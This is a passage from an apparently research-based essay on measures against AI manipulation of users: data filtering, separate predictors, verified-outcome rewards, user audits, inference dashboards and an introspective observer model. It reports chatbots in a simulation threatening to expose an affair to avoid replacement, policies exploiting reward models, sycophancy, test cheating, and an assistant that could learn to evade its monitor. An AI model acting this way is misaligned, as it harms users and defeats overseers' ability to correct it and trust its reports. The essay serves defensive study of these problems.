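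Shah's second objection is that developers who insist on avoiding human models would have to give up human oversight of a system's reasoning. Having people judge how a system reached an answer, as well as the answer itself, could make the system much safer. But their feedback on its reasoning contains a lot of information about them, and the system will learn from it.

Feedback on reasoning gives a system extra information about people, and the amount depends on the task. Shah guessed that the feedback might increase this information tenfold in a physics system (a number Shah admitted making up) but by only about 1% in a sales or marketing system, which needs such information anyway. Shah therefore favours steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

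By then, Garrabrant's strongest argument was about monitoring. If a system is meant to think only about physics, a monitor can raise an alarm whenever it starts reasoning about people. If it may model people, the monitor has to distinguish legitimate uses of that knowledge from manipulation, which is much harder. Shah agreed but was more optimistic that overseers could manage it. He also doubted that keeping a far more capable system ignorant of people would protect anyone, since it could learn about them quickly if that served its goals.

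Developers of today's chatbots have largely made this choice already. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves expected that training on human text and video would produce models of humans. Developers can now only decide what further information about people to add and what to remove.

### Banning data about human weaknesses

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, law professor Skladany (2025) proposes a legal ban on including behavioural economics and neuroscience research in training data. The ban would cover research on framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring, herd behaviour, and how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions. Skladany argues that developers can't expect safeguards on a chatbot's outputs to catch every attempt at manipulation, so they should also control the training data.

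The essay opens with a simulation by Anthropic in which chatbots found emails about an executive's affair and threatened to expose it to avoid being replaced. Withholding behavioural economics from a chatbot's training data wouldn't prevent such a threat, because it could learn from many novels and news stories that people try to keep affairs secret.

Filtering works well for some subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from training data while trying to keep related subjects such as biology. When they removed individual medical words and phrases, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions and was not noticeably worse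 at other subjects. Removing whole documents was much less effective, harming predictions of medical text only as much as a thirtyfold cut in computing power would.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. They could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, so web search could supply a chatbot with what the filter had removed.

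O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Manipulation involves both: the definition of anchoring is a precise fact, while opening a negotiation with an extreme price is a habit found in novels, sales scripts and stories about haggling. Filtering would probably make a model worse at a behavioural economics exam without making it much worse at haggling. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some French from stray phrases in English documents, so even scattered examples can teach a skill.

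The ban would also miss the most relevant data, because it covers theories about people but not ratings, choices or chat logs. The policies that Williams and colleagues trained didn't need such theories to learn which simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, because they learned it from the users' feedback.

Filtering also has drawbacks. A model with no knowledge of loss aversion would be worse at explaining to a customer why a "last chance" offer is hard to refuse. More generally, Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argues that with enough computing power, models may do better when developers don't filter out even low-quality text. Researchers could test Skladany's proposed ban by training two small models, one with the banned material and one without, and comparing how well they persuade people of false claims.

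### Using human data only as an auxiliary loss

Less drastic measures limit how human-response data affects training. One is to use the data only in an auxiliary loss, which does not reward the model for changing people's responses. Developers then remove the prediction head after training.

However, what the model has learned remains in its internal representations. If a later stage of training rewards approval, the model can use that knowledge to win it. The restriction therefore has to cover every later stage, and it is easy to break by accident because the same records can also train a reward model.

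Brain-tuning and eye-tracking experiments have tested whether auxiliary losses improve a model's abilities, with mixed results, but they haven't tested whether this restriction prevents manipulation. The restriction also requires developers to give up the most direct way to make a model's answers more popular. Developers can tell that it is failing if, after later training, evaluators approve more wrong answers from the model than from a copy trained on permuted data.

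### Keeping the predictor outside the policy

Developers could instead put the predictor in a separate model, but separate parameters aren't enough. In RLHF the reward model is usually a separate network, and the policy can still learn to exploit it because the policy is trained on its scores. Han and colleagues also gave persuaders a separate predictor, and after training with a reward for persuasion, these persuaders were more persuasive than those without a predictor. To keep the predictor's knowledge out of the policy, developers have to prevent the policy from reading the predictor's outputs and from training on its scores.

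The predictor can still help people check the assistant's work. For the loan agreement, it could mark the clauses most likely to confuse readers, and a human editor would decide what to change. If the assistant never sees the marks, it can't use them to choose where to hide an error. It may still have learned a good deal from ordinary text about which clauses confuse readers, so separation withholds only what the predictor would have added.

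This measure conflicts with the previous one because auxiliary training helps a model through shared representations, and full separation gives up that benefit. Separation also requires an editor's time. If developers keep adjusting the assistant until the predictor finds nothing to mark, they recreate the slow selection for undetected flaws that Kumar and Garrabrant described. A warning sign would be that the predictor marks fewer clauses over time while real readers remain just as confused. No study in this area has tested complete separation as a safeguard against manipulation.

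### Rewarding verified outcomes

When a program or an answer key can check the work, developers can reward correctness instead of approval, so a convincing wrong answer gets no reward. This measure has the best evidence, because models that Wen and colleagues rewarded for correctness misled human evaluators far less often.

The main limitation of automated checks is that they cover only some of what makes a draft good. A program can check that the fees in a loan agreement match the agreed terms, but not that the explanation is clear or the tone is polite. Developers could give no reward to drafts that fail the check and use people's ratings only to choose among those that pass. A charming explanation could not then make up for a wrong fee, though it could still hide problems that the program doesn't check. Developers would still need to test this suggestion with human evaluators.

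Rewarding correctness can also teach a policy to pass checks in unintended ways. Developers should keep some checks out of training, preferably ones written by different people. If the policy's score rises on the checks used in training but not on the withheld ones, the policy is learning to pass particular checks rather than to do the task.

### Auditing the mix of users

Ratings are often the only signal for advice on personal matters, so it matters who gives them. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, policies became more lenient as the share of validation seekers grew. Before training on users' feedback, developers could estimate how many of them reward agreement, and how strongly. If users rate agreement above honesty on some topic, such as quarrels with a partner, developers could leave ratings on that topic out of the reward.

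The experiments varied the mix of simulated users, so auditing real users is still a proposal. To find out which real users want validation, an auditor would have to ask them or read their private conversations. The auditor could also easily miss small groups. If 2% of users are susceptible, the auditor would have to examine 149 randomly chosen users to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and many more to estimate what such users reward.

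Excluding these users from training has a drawback too, because the policy then gets no training in responding well to them. The audit has failed if the trained policy becomes more likely to tell people who are at fault that they did nothing wrong. Developers should measure this separately for different kinds of user, since an average can hide harm to a small group.

### Showing users what the model infers

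A model can also infer things about its users that they haven't told it. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a panel that shows a chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Simple classifiers read these estimates from the internal representations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model. When a user corrects an entry, the system shifts the representations to match and writes a new answer.

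The chatbot's estimates of the user affected its answers. When the researchers set the user's status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before. In a study with 19 people, mostly students and researchers, three got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. The estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, they were right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women.

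A panel that warns of flattery would need to show what the model assumes the user wants. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe the users who sent requests for personal advice and similar messages. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12–16% of the descriptions. Shifting the models' internal representations of such assumptions reduced sycophancy, so the assumptions help to cause it. The researchers trace the problem to training on conversations between people. In their survey, people wanted objective information more often when asking an AI a question than when asking another person the same question.

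Such a panel can stop working after further training. Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between a model's assumption that the user wanted emotional support and how much its reply validated the user. In one further-trained model in *Social Priors* (2026), that correlation was −0.02, so a panel that showed only this assumption would have given no warning of validation. Validation in that model correlated more strongly with the assumption that the user was right (0.35).

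Some people also find the displays unpleasant. Five of the 19 participants in the 2024 study called the chatbot's estimates of them uncomfortable. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The users were more often curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, usually because it misrepresented them or seemed like something the system had no need to know. They were much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider using them. The researchers generated the inferences with their own software, so the study shows how people react to what a model could infer but doesn't show which inferences ChatGPT actually used.

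A display may also reassure people without helping them. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), showing users a chatbot's internal traits increased their trust in it but not their confidence in predicting its behaviour. None of these studies tested whether a display makes people harder to manipulate. An editable display would also let users ask for flattery. A display isn't working if correcting an entry doesn't change the chatbot's answers, or if users trust the chatbot more without catching more of its mistakes.

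### Asking whether the user's opinion changed the answer

Even an accurate panel doesn't show whether an inference about the user changed a particular answer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a way to train a model to report this.

The researchers added a new role, called the observer, to the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same parameters as the assistant and answers questions about it in the third person. The researchers trained the observer on about 45,000 examples, some with questions about what the assistant was about to do and others with questions about a reply it had already given. They later used reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason before answering. Throughout, they also trained the assistant to keep its original behaviour.

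One test measured whether the observer could detect sycophancy in the assistant, using 1,500 cases based on Reddit posts about personal conflicts. The assistant first judged each case from three differently worded prompts that gave no opinion, and then from a version that added an opinion contradicting its verdict. For example, one person asked whether it was wrong not to tip when picking up food. The assistant said no in 14 of 15 attempts, but when the user said it was wrong, the assistant said yes in 4 of 5. The observer saw only the version with the opinion and had to say whether the verdict would have been different without it.

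Four other tests covered lies, cheating on programming tasks, false claims such as being human, and numerical estimates distorted by irrelevant values. The table gives each method's average AUROC across all five tests. AUROC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen case of the behaviour higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Average AUROC |
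|---|---|
| Separate observer | 0.907 |
| Same kind of training, but the assistant reports on itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained for general honesty | 0.864 |
| Another model reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| Decoder reads the assistant's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Original assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The observer's advantage was largest for sycophancy and distorted estimates. The larger models learned from the same data but had no access to the assistant's internal workings, so their poor results suggest that sharing the assistant's parameters helps. These scores come from immediate answers. When the observer reasoned before stating a probability, it scored 0.823, about the same as another model that read the conversation.

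Training the observer also changed the assistant. After the training, the score for questioning the assistant directly about its behaviour rose from 0.776 to 0.892, and the researchers don't know why. Two roles that share parameters could also share faults. The researchers therefore advise against rewarding the assistant based on the observer's reports, since this could teach it to evade the observer.

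The study covers one model with its reasoning turned off, and its test of cheating had only 40 cases. For a simple question, a developer can skip the observer and ask the assistant again without the user's opinion. An observer would be more useful in a long conversation, where the opinion may run through dozens of messages and be hard to remove. Developers can still remove it by hand from a random sample of conversations and rerun the assistant. If the observer's answers match these reruns less and less often, it is no longer a reliable guide to what the assistant would have said without the opinion.
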